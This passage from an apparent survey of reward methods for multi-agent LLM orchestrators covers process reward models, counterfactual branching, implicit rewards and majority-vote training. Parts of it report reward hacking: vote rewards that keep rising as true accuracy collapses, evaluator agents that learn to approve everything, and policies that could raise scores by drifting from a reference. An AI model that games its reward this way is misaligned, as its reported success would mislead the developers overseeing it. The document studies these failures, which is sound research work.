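The second term is large for messages that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. Because the search favours branches that have done well, Q estimates how a message turns out under this search, which may differ from how it would turn out if the agents continued without the search.

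Yazdani and colleagues then pair messages that branch from the same point, label the one with the higher Q the winner, and train a scorer on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both messages in a pair share the same question and history, so the scorer cannot get the comparison right just by recognising an easy question. However, any difference in Q is enough to form a pair, even if a Q comes from a single visit, so a message that succeeded on its only visit beats one that succeeded on seven of eight.

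For comparison, Yazdani and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on the same runs, using only the final results. With scorers of equal size and similar search budgets, MASPRM beat this model on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logic, by 2.0 to 3.0 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 4.1 to 14.5 points with 7 billion. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the agent team reached 82.9%.

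These are good results, but the two scorers differ in their training loss as well as in what they score, so intermediate labels may not explain the whole gap. The best scorer was also much larger than the agents it guided, which had only 1.5 billion parameters. When Wang and colleagues used a small reward model to choose among a large model's solutions, it did worse than a majority vote. MASPRM only steers the search for an answer and doesn't train the agents, so the experiments don't test whether its scores stay reliable when a policy learns to raise them.

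### Branching at the orchestrator's decisions

In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) train an orchestrator that works in rounds. In each round, it proposes a milestone, such as a complete table of road deaths, then writes a plan that divides the milestone into sub-tasks, records which sub-tasks need another's output, and assigns each to a sub-agent. Sub-tasks that don't depend on one another run in parallel. The orchestrator then reads the combined results and either proposes another milestone or answers the question.

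Training starts from several complete runs on the same question. The algorithm picks milestones and plans at random in these runs, has the orchestrator write new versions, and runs the system to the end from there. It repeats this for several rounds, and each new run adds evidence about the decisions that led to it. With four initial runs, two branching points in each and two rounds, a question can produce up to 16 additional runs.

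*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower change. Its orchestrator specifies the whole team before any agent starts. The specification lists each agent's role and specific duty, its capacity level (how powerful a model to use), and the agents whose output it receives. The algorithm edits one of these fields, runs the edited team, and compares its reward with the original's.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed |
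|---|---|---|
| E3-Orch, milestone branch | The milestone and its plan | The history before the milestone |
| E3-Orch, plan branch | The plan | The history and the milestone |
| COLLATOR | One duty, capacity level or dependency | The rest of the specification |

In an E3-Orch branch, the orchestrator also remakes all its later decisions. A new plan therefore gets credit for opportunities the orchestrator later uses, and blame for later mistakes. COLLATOR's orchestrator makes no later decisions, so its comparison isolates the edited field better, but it cannot capture how a different duty would have required different colleagues. Both methods keep the sub-agents' models frozen, though the sub-agents' replies can differ from run to run.

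Neither method needs a trained reward model to make these comparisons. E3-Orch converts the results into a reward with a formula. Suppose that n runs pass through a decision and k of them succeed. Liu and colleagues start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and update this on the results. The reward is the probability that the decision's success rate exceeds that of an imaginary decision with no successes in n runs:

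reward = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) ÷ B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. The formula gives these rewards:

| Successful runs | Success rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.999 |

The formula measures the evidence that a decision does better than certain failure, which is a low standard. A decision that succeeded twice in eight runs gets a higher reward than one that succeeded on its only run. The gap between two and six successes, which is the whole effect in the delegation example, shrinks to 0.10. E3-Orch later rescales rewards across decisions of the same type, but that stretches every gap equally. The formula suits hard tasks, where most branches fail and any success is informative, but it hardly separates good decisions from mediocre ones on tasks that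 the orchestrator often solves.

Two further rewards cover cost and completeness. The cost reward compares a decision only with its siblings, which share the same history, and is positive if the rest of the run costs less than their average. The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan has a valid format and can run. Liu and colleagues rescale the three rewards separately and add them with weights. E3-Orch can therefore reward a failed run for its low cost, and relies on the performance reward to outweigh this, whereas ToolOrchestra gives every failed rollout a reward of zero.

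E3-Orch beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, tasks in simulated environments and web research. It also scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as high on a measure of performance relative to cost. Tests that removed individual components indicated that the branching contributed to both improvements.

COLLATOR turns its comparison into a preference between two pieces of text. If the original team's reward exceeds the edited team's by ΔR, the loss is

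loss = −w × log sigmoid(β × sign(ΔR) × (s_original − s_edited))

Here s is the average log-probability that the orchestrator gives to the tokens in the field, β sets how sharply the loss reacts, and w grows with the size of ΔR up to a limit. Differences smaller than a set minimum have no effect. Suppose the checking agent runs on a large model, and a smaller one gives the same correct answer with fewer tokens. The reward includes a bonus for using fewer tokens, so ΔR is negative and training makes the orchestrator less likely to choose the large model for that field. This loss applies only to that field, but ordinary GRPO runs alongside it on the whole specification.

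Every edit simplifies the team by deleting a dependency, replacing a specific duty with a generic one, or lowering the capacity by one level. The edits can show that a large model was unnecessary, but the orchestrator has to learn from other GRPO samples that a larger one would have helped. If both versions of a team succeed 75% of the time and each runs once, one will succeed and the other fail in 37.5% of comparisons, and the edited field will be credited or blamed for a difference due to chance.

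COLLATOR had the best average among the multi-agent methods that Chen and colleagues compared on six benchmarks, and it improved the trade-off between accuracy and token use. The benchmarks cover school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. Counterfactual runs are practical on such tasks but would be much less practical on the speed-limit question.

### Scoring an orchestration without running it

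*MAS-Gate* (2026) uses models to estimate the impact of each node in an execution trace, then combines the average impact with whether the answer was correct. The orchestrator trains on this combined reward with GRPO. This method provides a detailed reward with less compute because it doesn't run alternative branches, but the sub-agents still have to produce the trace.

*Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called OrchRM. It builds win-lose pairs without human annotation from intermediate artifacts, the material a team produces on the way to its answer. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these pairs then evaluates orchestration directly, so a developer does not have to run the sub-agents for each new score.

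For the speed-limit question, such a model could help in two ways. During training, the orchestrator would write eight plans, and the reward model's scores for them would replace outcome rewards in GRPO. When the system is in use, the orchestrator could again write eight plans, and the system would run only the highest-scoring one. Choosing among several attempts is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on a question to get a better answer.

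Scoring plans with a reward model can take far fewer tokens than running them all. In an invented example, one run of the three sub-agents uses 115,000 tokens, so 10,000 runs would use 1.15 billion. If the developer makes only 1,000 runs to collect training pairs, those use 115 million tokens, and scoring 10,000 plans at 2,000 tokens each adds 20 million. The total is 135 million, about 8.5 times fewer than for 10,000 runs. The saving grows with the number of plans that one reward model can score before the developer has to collect new runs.

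Tsang and colleagues report that OrchRM improved the token efficiency of training by up to 10 times and the accuracy of test-time scaling by up to 8%. They found gains in mathematical reasoning, question answering with web search, and questions that require linking several facts. The abstract doesn't give average gains or name the baselines used for comparison. It also doesn't specify whether 8% means percentage points, or whether the token count includes the runs that supplied the pairs. Tsang and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress.

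The abstract does not identify the artifacts or the rule for choosing the winning orchestration either, and both matter a lot to what the model learns. The model would learn which plans tend to succeed if the rule is based on final answers, but it might learn which plans produce confident replies if the rule is based on how a sub-agent's reply looks.

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents bid for the next turn without an orchestrator. To judge a bid, the algorithm restores the state at that turn and resamples the winner's bid up to three times until it falls below the runner-up's. The runner-up then acts, the run continues, and the algorithm uses the final returns to choose the preferred bid. If all three new bids are still too high, the algorithm drops the turn from this part of the training. Both bids in a pair start from the same state, as in MASPRM,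 so neither benefits from an easier position.

Any model that scores a plan in advance predicts its outcome from how similar plans have turned out. This has the advantage of averaging over the luck of individual runs. But a score based only on the plan can't reflect whether the search agent will return a table with gaps in a particular run, or whether the orchestrator will notice. Decisions about combining results and stopping depend on what the sub-agents returned, so a model that scores those decisions needs at least that output as input.

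### Outcome labels inside "self-supervised"

Tsang and colleagues call OrchRM self-supervised, a term for training in which the labels come from the data itself. The subtitle of *Math-Shepherd* similarly includes the phrase "without Human Annotations". No person labels the steps in that method, but the counting requires a reference answer. Yang and colleagues use the better term "reference-dependent" for methods that score automatically against an available target.

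Training a reward model on pairs makes its dependence on correctness labels harder to spot. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a common recipe in which a program sorts sampled outputs into correct and incorrect ones and pairs one of each. The Bradley-Terry loss then refers only to winners and losers, but the correctness labels determined which output was the winner.

In fact, the reward model can recover nearly everything that the labels contained. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability p and plan B with probability q. The developer runs each once and keeps the pair only if one succeeds and the other fails. A is then the winner with probability

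p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = sigmoid(log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − log(q ÷ (1 − q)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each plan's reward equal to the log-odds of its success. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.5, A wins 75% of the retained pairs, and the ideal reward gap is about 1.1. With enough pairs, the reward model learns each plan's log-odds of success, up to an unknown added constant. An outcome reward model trained on right-or-wrong labels estimates the same probabilities of success.

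Pairing runs is still useful because it saves people from labelling steps, but it does not remove the need for reference answers. It is unclear from OrchRM's abstract whether its pairs rely on checked answers, so "self-supervised" might mean only that nobody compared the orchestrations by hand.

### Labels that depend on who finishes the run

Labels computed from continuations also depend on the agents that carry out the continuations. Wang and colleagues used single models to continue solutions to school mathematics problems. They found that larger models produced better labels, and that a model did noticeably worse when its training data left out the questions it had to complete.

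In an agent team, the frozen sub-agents are part of the completer. Suppose the orchestrator sends the coding agent a brief that omits the years. A strong coding agent infers the years from the table and succeeds in seven of eight runs, while a weak one succeeds in two. The same brief therefore gets a soft label of 0.88 with the strong agent and 0.25 with the weak one.

For an orchestrator that will always work with the strong agent, 0.88 is arguably the right label, because a longer brief would gain little. The label may no longer be right if the team changes, which may partly explain why ToolOrchestra did worse with an unfamiliar pool of models. Liu and colleagues report that E3-Orch's policy does transfer to sub-agents introduced only during evaluation. It receives a profile of each sub-agent's abilities, cost and tools, which gives it information about a new team. A reward model that never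 sees such a profile would keep scoring plans as if the old team were still in place.

Training also changes the orchestrator, which may make a reward model trained on its earlier runs less useful. *Math-Shepherd* reports a small example. On a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions with the step reward model gave 37.3% before reinforcement learning, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the reward model gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy, and propose repeating the process, which for an orchestrator means generating new runs.

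### Right answers for bad reasons

A faulty step can lead to a correct answer. If the search agent returns injuries instead of deaths, and injuries also fell by 23%, every continuation will match the reference answer and the mistaken search will look perfect. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team had people read one model's solutions to mathematics problems that had correct final answers. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share rose with problem difficulty.

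Reward models trained on continuations tend to miss faulty steps in solutions that reach a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues collected such solutions and tested whether reward models could find the fault. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data found it in 3.8% of cases, averaged over four sets of problems. The same base model found it in 38.2% after training on PRM800K, a collection of solutions with steps labelled by people.

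They also compared sources of labels more broadly, using two tests. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the first faulty step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so it is high only if both are high. In the best-of-eight test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

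| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, despite being the smallest dataset. Labels from the judge also worked better than labels from continuations on the same 860,000 solutions. Continuation labels had an advantage on GSM8K, the easiest of the four sets in ProcessBench, but on Omni-MATH, the hardest, they scored 19.8, compared with 36.1 for the judge's labels and 44.3 for human labels.

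The order among the last three reverses when the models are used to pick final answers. This is understandable because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, continuations estimate the chance of future success, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. ProcessBench measures only step correctness. An orchestrator's developer may well care more about future success, in which case a label that forgives a recoverable error is appropriate. However, the best-of-eight results offer only weak support for continuations, because they span less than two points and a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four reward models.

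Developers can combine two imperfect sources of labels to identify faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the labels from the continuations and from a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This consensus filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on those solutions found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

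In a larger experiment, after filtering cut three million examples to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better than soft ones, a difference that noise had hidden. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a larger share of a step's eight continuations to succeed before counting the step as correct, and every increase made the reward model worse. They recommend calling a step faulty only if all eight fail. Under that rule, the harmful delegation from the speed-limit example counts as correct, so a developer who wants to discourage it needs to use the difference in success rates or a judge.

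The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model that had served as the judge. The filter thus seems to have removed some of the judge's errors along with those of the continuations. It cannot remove errors that both sources share, and it also discards some useful examples. If the judge calls a brief vague but a capable sub-agent succeeds every time anyway, the two sources disagree and the filter discards the example. Such cases could make up a large part of what an orchestrator has to learn.

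The continuations also take up more of the filter's compute than its other half. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) replaces them with a single pass in which a language model compares each step with a worked reference solution. The resulting labels gave results competitive with those from tree search, at 2.3 times the speed when measured in tokens, and the errors in the two kinds of label were complementary. However, the method requires worked solutions, which take people more effort to write than answers. A worked solution to the speed-limit question would have to cover searches and delegations, and an orchestrator could reasonably depart from it at almost every step.

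Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead build recovery into the reward model. For each step, the model estimates the probability that the step breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs faulty reasoning:

P(sound now) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + P(faulty before) × repair

Suppose a run is sound until the orchestrator sends a vague brief that has a 0.6 probability of breaking it. The chance that the run is still sound is then 0.4. The checking agent examines the result, with a 0.02 probability of breaking a sound run and a 0.7 probability of repairing a broken one. The chance that the run is sound rises to 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.81. The brief gets a low score even if the run ends well, and the check gets credit for the repair.

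The method trains the intermediate values on step labels and the final value on outcome labels, which are plentiful. In tests on single models, it improved on Zhang and colleagues' reward model by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Its step labels came from a fifth of PRM800K, about 53,000 human-labelled samples based on Zhang and colleagues' count of the collection. The collections of agent failures described earlier contain a few hundred traces each.

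## Rewards from model probabilities and agreement

Labelled agent runs are scarce, and continuing a run many times from each decision uses a lot of tokens. Some methods avoid both problems by computing a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Others reward agreement among several attempts at one question or among agents that discuss an answer. Most of the evidence comes from single models doing mathematics.

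### Splitting an outcome score across steps

An outcome reward model normally returns one number for a whole solution. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define that number so that it splits into step scores. They start with two copies of a language model and train only one. If π is the trained copy and π_ref the frozen one, called the reference, the score of a solution y is

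r(y) = β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

where β sets the scale. A high score means that training has made this solution more probable than it was. For training, sigmoid(r) serves as the predicted probability that the final answer is correct. The loss is −log sigmoid(r) for a correct solution and −log(1 − sigmoid(r)) for a wrong one, so the method needs outcome labels but no step labels. Yuan and colleagues got theirs by comparing answers with references.

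The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

r(y) = sum over steps of β log(π(step | earlier text) ÷ π_ref(step | earlier text))

Each term is the implicit process reward of one step. Suppose an orchestrator working on the speed-limit question first writes a search brief and then asks the coding agent to estimate the missing years. With β at 1, the scores might be:

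| Step | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search brief | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | +1.39 |
| Request for estimates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Both steps | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2 | +0.69 |

The whole run gets a positive score, but the request for estimates lowers it. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05, which would shrink the three rewards to 0.07, −0.03 and 0.03.

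The running total after a step has a meaning too. Take every way in which the reference model might finish the solution and average exp(r ÷ β) over these endings, weighted by their probability. Since exp(r ÷ β) equals π(y) ÷ π_ref(y), the reference probabilities of the remaining text cancel and leave the ratio for the text so far. The running total is therefore

β log(average of exp(r ÷ β) over possible endings)

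This always lies between the plain average of the final scores and the highest one, which correspond to *Math-Shepherd*'s soft and hard labels, respectively. However, the reward model predicts these scores, so if it misjudges whole runs, the split passes its mistakes on to the steps.

In tests on mathematics problems, the implicit rewards were used to select from 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three language models. The best version averaged 50.4% correct, compared with 47.8% for a reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* on the same data. A version that averaged 48.4% needed 38.8 times less computation than *Math-Shepherd* to collect data and train.

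A control experiment makes the result less impressive. The three models averaged about 39% with a single attempt. When Yuan and colleagues ranked solutions by the starting model's probabilities, without training it as a reward model, the average rose to 45.8%. The method's training therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement over one attempt. However, the starting model had already gone through preference learning, so its probabilities reflected earlier feedback on responses.

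*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses outcome labels more crudely, marking every step of a solution as right if the final answer is correct and as wrong if it is not. Many of these labels are false, so the model can also put some probability on a third option, the buffer. Suppose a sensible search brief is labelled wrong because its run failed, and the model gives it 0.3 for right, 0.3 for wrong and 0.4 for the buffer. The loss is −log(0.3 + 0.4), or 0.36, when the buffer counts and −log(0.3), or 1.20, when it doesn't. A random draw decides whether the buffer counts, because if it always did, the model could put all its probability there and learn nothing.

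FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a similar model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels and 56.5 for one trained on human labels. In a smaller experiment, adding the random draw raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3. Sun and colleagues raised it to 49.1 by also tripling the weight of the last step, whose label is the most reliable. The method was also erratic, scoring higher with 20% of the training data than with 40%, 60% or 80%.

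### Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

When a model solves a mathematics problem, it writes every token of the solution itself. An orchestrator also receives text from outside, and the same request to the search agent may return a complete table one day and a table with gaps the next. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that the log-ratio no longer equals the reward in such a setting. They prove that it can instead equal the advantage of an action, which is arguably more useful. This advantage is the expected return after the action minus the value of the situation in which the agent took it. GRPO's advantage, by contrast, compares whole rollouts.

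Suppose reinforcement learning maximises expected return minus β times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For each situation s, the best possible policy π* then satisfies

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) ÷ β)

Q is the expected return after action a, averaged over whatever the tools might send back. V is the value of the situation and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

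β log(π*(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage. With β at 1, if reinforcement learning raised the probability of delegating to the coding agent from 0.1 to 0.3, that delegation scores +1.10. If it lowered the probability of calling the checking agent from 0.4 to 0.2, that call scores −0.69. A developer can compute these scores from the two models alone, without further training.

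The proof assumes that the trained model is the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which Oh and colleagues concede is hard to check for public models. It also assumes access to the real reference model, but companies rarely release the intermediate versions they trained from, so the experiments mostly use the public base model. For training methods that clip each change instead of applying an explicit penalty, Oh and colleagues show only that small changes keep the model near the reference, a much weaker result than the ratio being equal to the advantage.

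Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is an advantage under whatever reward the original developer used. The method needs no new labels, but people may well have supplied answers or preferences for the earlier training.

In the main test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and one attempt was selected using the progress advantage. The benchmarks cover multi-turn tool calls (BFCLv4), online shopping (WebShop), general tasks with tools (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (part of τ²-Bench). Each cell below gives success rates for Gemma4-4B, then Qwen3.5-9B.

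| Benchmark | One greedy attempt | Average of eight | Chosen by progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 |
| WebShop | 32.0 / 21.0 | 41.6 / 26.4 | 45.0 / 42.0 |
| AgentDojo | 48.5 / 94.8 | 38.8 / 89.0 | 43.3 / 91.8 |
| τ²-Bench airline | 34.0 / 60.0 | 34.5 / 64.8 | 48.0 / 72.0 |
| Mean | 33.4 / 54.6 | 33.1 / 54.7 | 38.8 / 62.1 |

Choosing among eight attempts gives large gains on WebShop and the airline tasks, but it only ties with a single greedy attempt on BFCLv4 and does worse than one on AgentDojo. A greedy attempt always takes the most probable next token. The best trained reward model averaged 33.6 and 54.9, although it was trained on other kinds of task. Oh and colleagues combined token scores into a run score using whichever rule worked best for each task, which a developer without labels could not do. They report that a single fixed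 rule still beat the alternatives.

The score can also predict whether a finished run succeeded. On airline tasks, a successful run of Gemma4-4B outscored a failed one 86.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the runs. On retail tasks, the judge predicted success much better than the score did for three of the four models tested. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the retail result deserves at least as much attention.

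In one experiment, Oh and colleagues scored the steps in failed agent-team runs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and took the lowest-scoring step as the decisive error. On the hand-built teams, the accuracy was close to that of AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for this task, though the task remained difficult for every method.

Oh and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with a known reference to measure how much worse a substitute performs. They trained a small model on two puzzle games and used the progress advantage to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. On Sokoban, where moves have certain results, using the true reference selected a successful attempt every time, while using the public base model improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended 80% of the time, even the true reference fell far short of perfect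 selection, as expected, because the advantage measures a decision before its random outcome is known.

The experiments use the signal only to score finished runs, not as a training reward. To train with it, the developer would need to keep both scoring models fixed. If the ratio used the orchestrator's own changing probabilities, the orchestrator could raise its average score just by moving away from the reference.

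### Locating the first error without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also remove the outcome labels. They insert a plus sign after each step that a solution is supposed to have right and a minus sign after the first step it is supposed to have wrong. A language model then assigns a probability to each sign. The score for a first error at step j is

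score(j) = log P(minus after step j) + sum of log P(plus) over the earlier steps

If there is no error, the score adds up log P(plus) over all the steps. Suppose a three-step solution has plus probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, each assuming that the earlier steps carry plus signs, with minus taking the remainder. The candidates then have these probabilities:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
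|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.70 | 0.665 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 0.114 |
| None | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.171 |

Using a language model to score possible positions of the first error in one solution at a time is a form of language-model judging. Gadetsky and colleagues improved on this by placing several marked solutions in one prompt and scoring them jointly, so that the earlier solutions acted as examples for the later ones. However, the joint score could become very high when every solution was marked as having its first error at the same position, wherever the real errors were. They added a correction for this, then trained a separate process reward model to find the positions with the highest joint scores.

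On the four parts of ProcessBench, the trained model averaged 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same language model scoring solutions one at a time. Its average was lower than those of FreePRM and the model trained on human labels, though the base models differ. When choosing among eight solutions, it scored 60.1%, and a counterpart trained on human step labels scored 60.0%. All the other reward models in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test hardly distinguishes good labels from poor ones.

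In reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about 4 points more when trained on the unsupervised rewards than on checked answers. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on the twin's rewards alone collapsed within 50 iterations, while training on the unsupervised rewards ran to the end with no sign of reward hacking. On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, both reward models eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

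All of this evidence concerns steps in mathematical reasoning, where a false equation is wrong as soon as the model writes it. Whether a delegation was a mistake may depend on what the sub-agent returns. The orchestrator may also recover from a mistaken delegation, and a method that looks for the first error does not account for this.

### Rewarding the majority

With majority voting, the developer runs the same question several times and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout whose answer matches the most common one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that this reinforces agreement whether or not the common answer is right.

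Suppose the correct answer to the speed-limit question is a fall of 23%. In five of eight rollouts, the search agent returns injuries instead of deaths, and the orchestrator reports 18%. Two rollouts report 23% and one reports 30%. The average vote reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO computes these advantages:

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the vote | Advantage with the reference answer |
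|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 23% | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 30% | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Training makes the mistaken answer more likely and the correct one less likely. The next vote will probably have a larger wrong majority.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyze what happens when a model is repeatedly rewarded for giving its own majority answer. If p is the probability of that answer and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the current policy, the optimal update multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β at 1, a probability of 0.625 would rise to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up giving the initial majority answer every time, as long as the majority doesn't change and each update strengthens it.

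*Co-RL* (2026) analyses a case with two competing answers and finds that training pushes the probability of the correct answer towards 1 if it starts above 0.5 and towards 0 if it starts below. *Co-RL* instead trains agents on each other's majority answers, so one agent's improvement depends on whether its peer is right. This can correct an agent that is usually wrong, provided its peer doesn't make the same mistake, but copies of one model often share mistakes.

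Another approach rewards the model's own confidence. Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving every token the same probability. Other versions reward a high probability for the whole text, or low entropy, meaning little spread in the next-token distributions. He et al. argue that all of these rewards sharpen preferences the model already has, and they found that each fails differently. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a fifty-token answer has a probability of 0.005. Entropy rewards led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. For an orchestrator, a reward for whole-text probability would presumably favour briefs that leave out information.

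### When wrong votes help and when training collapses

Training on votes often works anyway. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier method, TTRL, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among its own sampled answers. The accuracy of the model's majority answer on 500 mathematics problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. It could not have risen if training only moved the model's answers to each question towards the initial majority.

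The explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* is that training adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total to shared parameters. At usual batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first batch for one model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

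Voting works when its errors are unrelated. Over 100 questions, updates that share a direction add up to 100 times the size of one, while unrelated errors add up to only about 10 times. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues found that the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the one from correct answers, within measurement error. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct rewards did not change the direction either, although in theory it cuts the expected update to 40% of its original size. When the same share was reversed by a common rule, which penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, the directions no longer matched. Even in the favourable case, training on correct answers gave better results on new problems than training on votes.

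According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), shared errors are also the cause of collapse. If changing a parameter moves all answers in the same direction, for example towards one value or format, it raises the reward on every question at once. In the experiments, removing this shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

He and colleagues observed such a collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on correct answers. Then true accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. Changing the training settings altered the timing of the collapse but didn't prevent it. Even with the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps.

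With 32 or 128 training problems, performance stayed stable for the full 600 steps, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics* also found more collapse with larger sets, and attributes it to each added problem contributing signal to a shared direction. It also describes conditions in which adding data no longer causes collapse, so 128 is not a general limit. For practical use, He and colleagues recommend test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the small set of questions it has to answer.

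To find out whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces them, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. Yet training on single problems that the model mostly got wrong could correct its answers to two other problems. Because errors can't cancel in a batch of one, the most likely explanation is that sharpening carried over to problems on which the model's most confident answers were already right.

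How long majority voting works as a reward also depends on the starting model. The rewards of Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no connection with correct answers by step 200, and those of Llama-3.1-8B by step 40. A related Qwen model that had already learned from worked reasoning stayed above 80% accuracy throughout. He and colleagues use this difference to predict how much a model will gain from training on correct answers. Models that train longer on their own votes before collapsing tend to gain more. Across seven models, this test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs and needed no reference answers.

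### Rewards from a discussion

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, replace the vote with an argument. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for flaws in it, and a third reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. A score of 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism unhelpful, and a score of 1 means that the criticism identified a fatal mistake. The rewards are

solution reward = (score − 1) ÷ 2

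evaluation reward = 1 − solution reward

If the scorer gives the speed-limit answer a 2 because the criticism exposed a minor flaw, both agents get 0.5. The scorer gets 0 for a valid score and −1 for an unreadable one, so no reward depends on whether the score was right. A persuasive but false criticism can therefore earn the evaluator a full point.

The opposed rewards do prevent a simpler failure. When Xue and colleagues removed the scorer and let evaluators support or reject solutions directly, the agents learned to approve everything and the reward climbed towards its maximum. When they removed the evaluator instead, the scorers became steadily stricter. Both versions ended up worse than the untrained agents. In the full method, average rewards stayed near 0.5, which they take as a sign of stable training. But the solution and evaluation rewards always sum to 1, so the formula produces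 an average near 0.5 regardless of quality.

They trained four copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 tasks in mathematics, coding and science. The results on GSM8K depend heavily on how the agents work afterwards:

| Setup | Untrained | After TTRL | After CoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| One agent, several attempts | 85.4 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| AutoGen conversation | 52.6 | 41.0 | 72.4 |
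| Debate | 84.6 | 86.2 | 85.2 |

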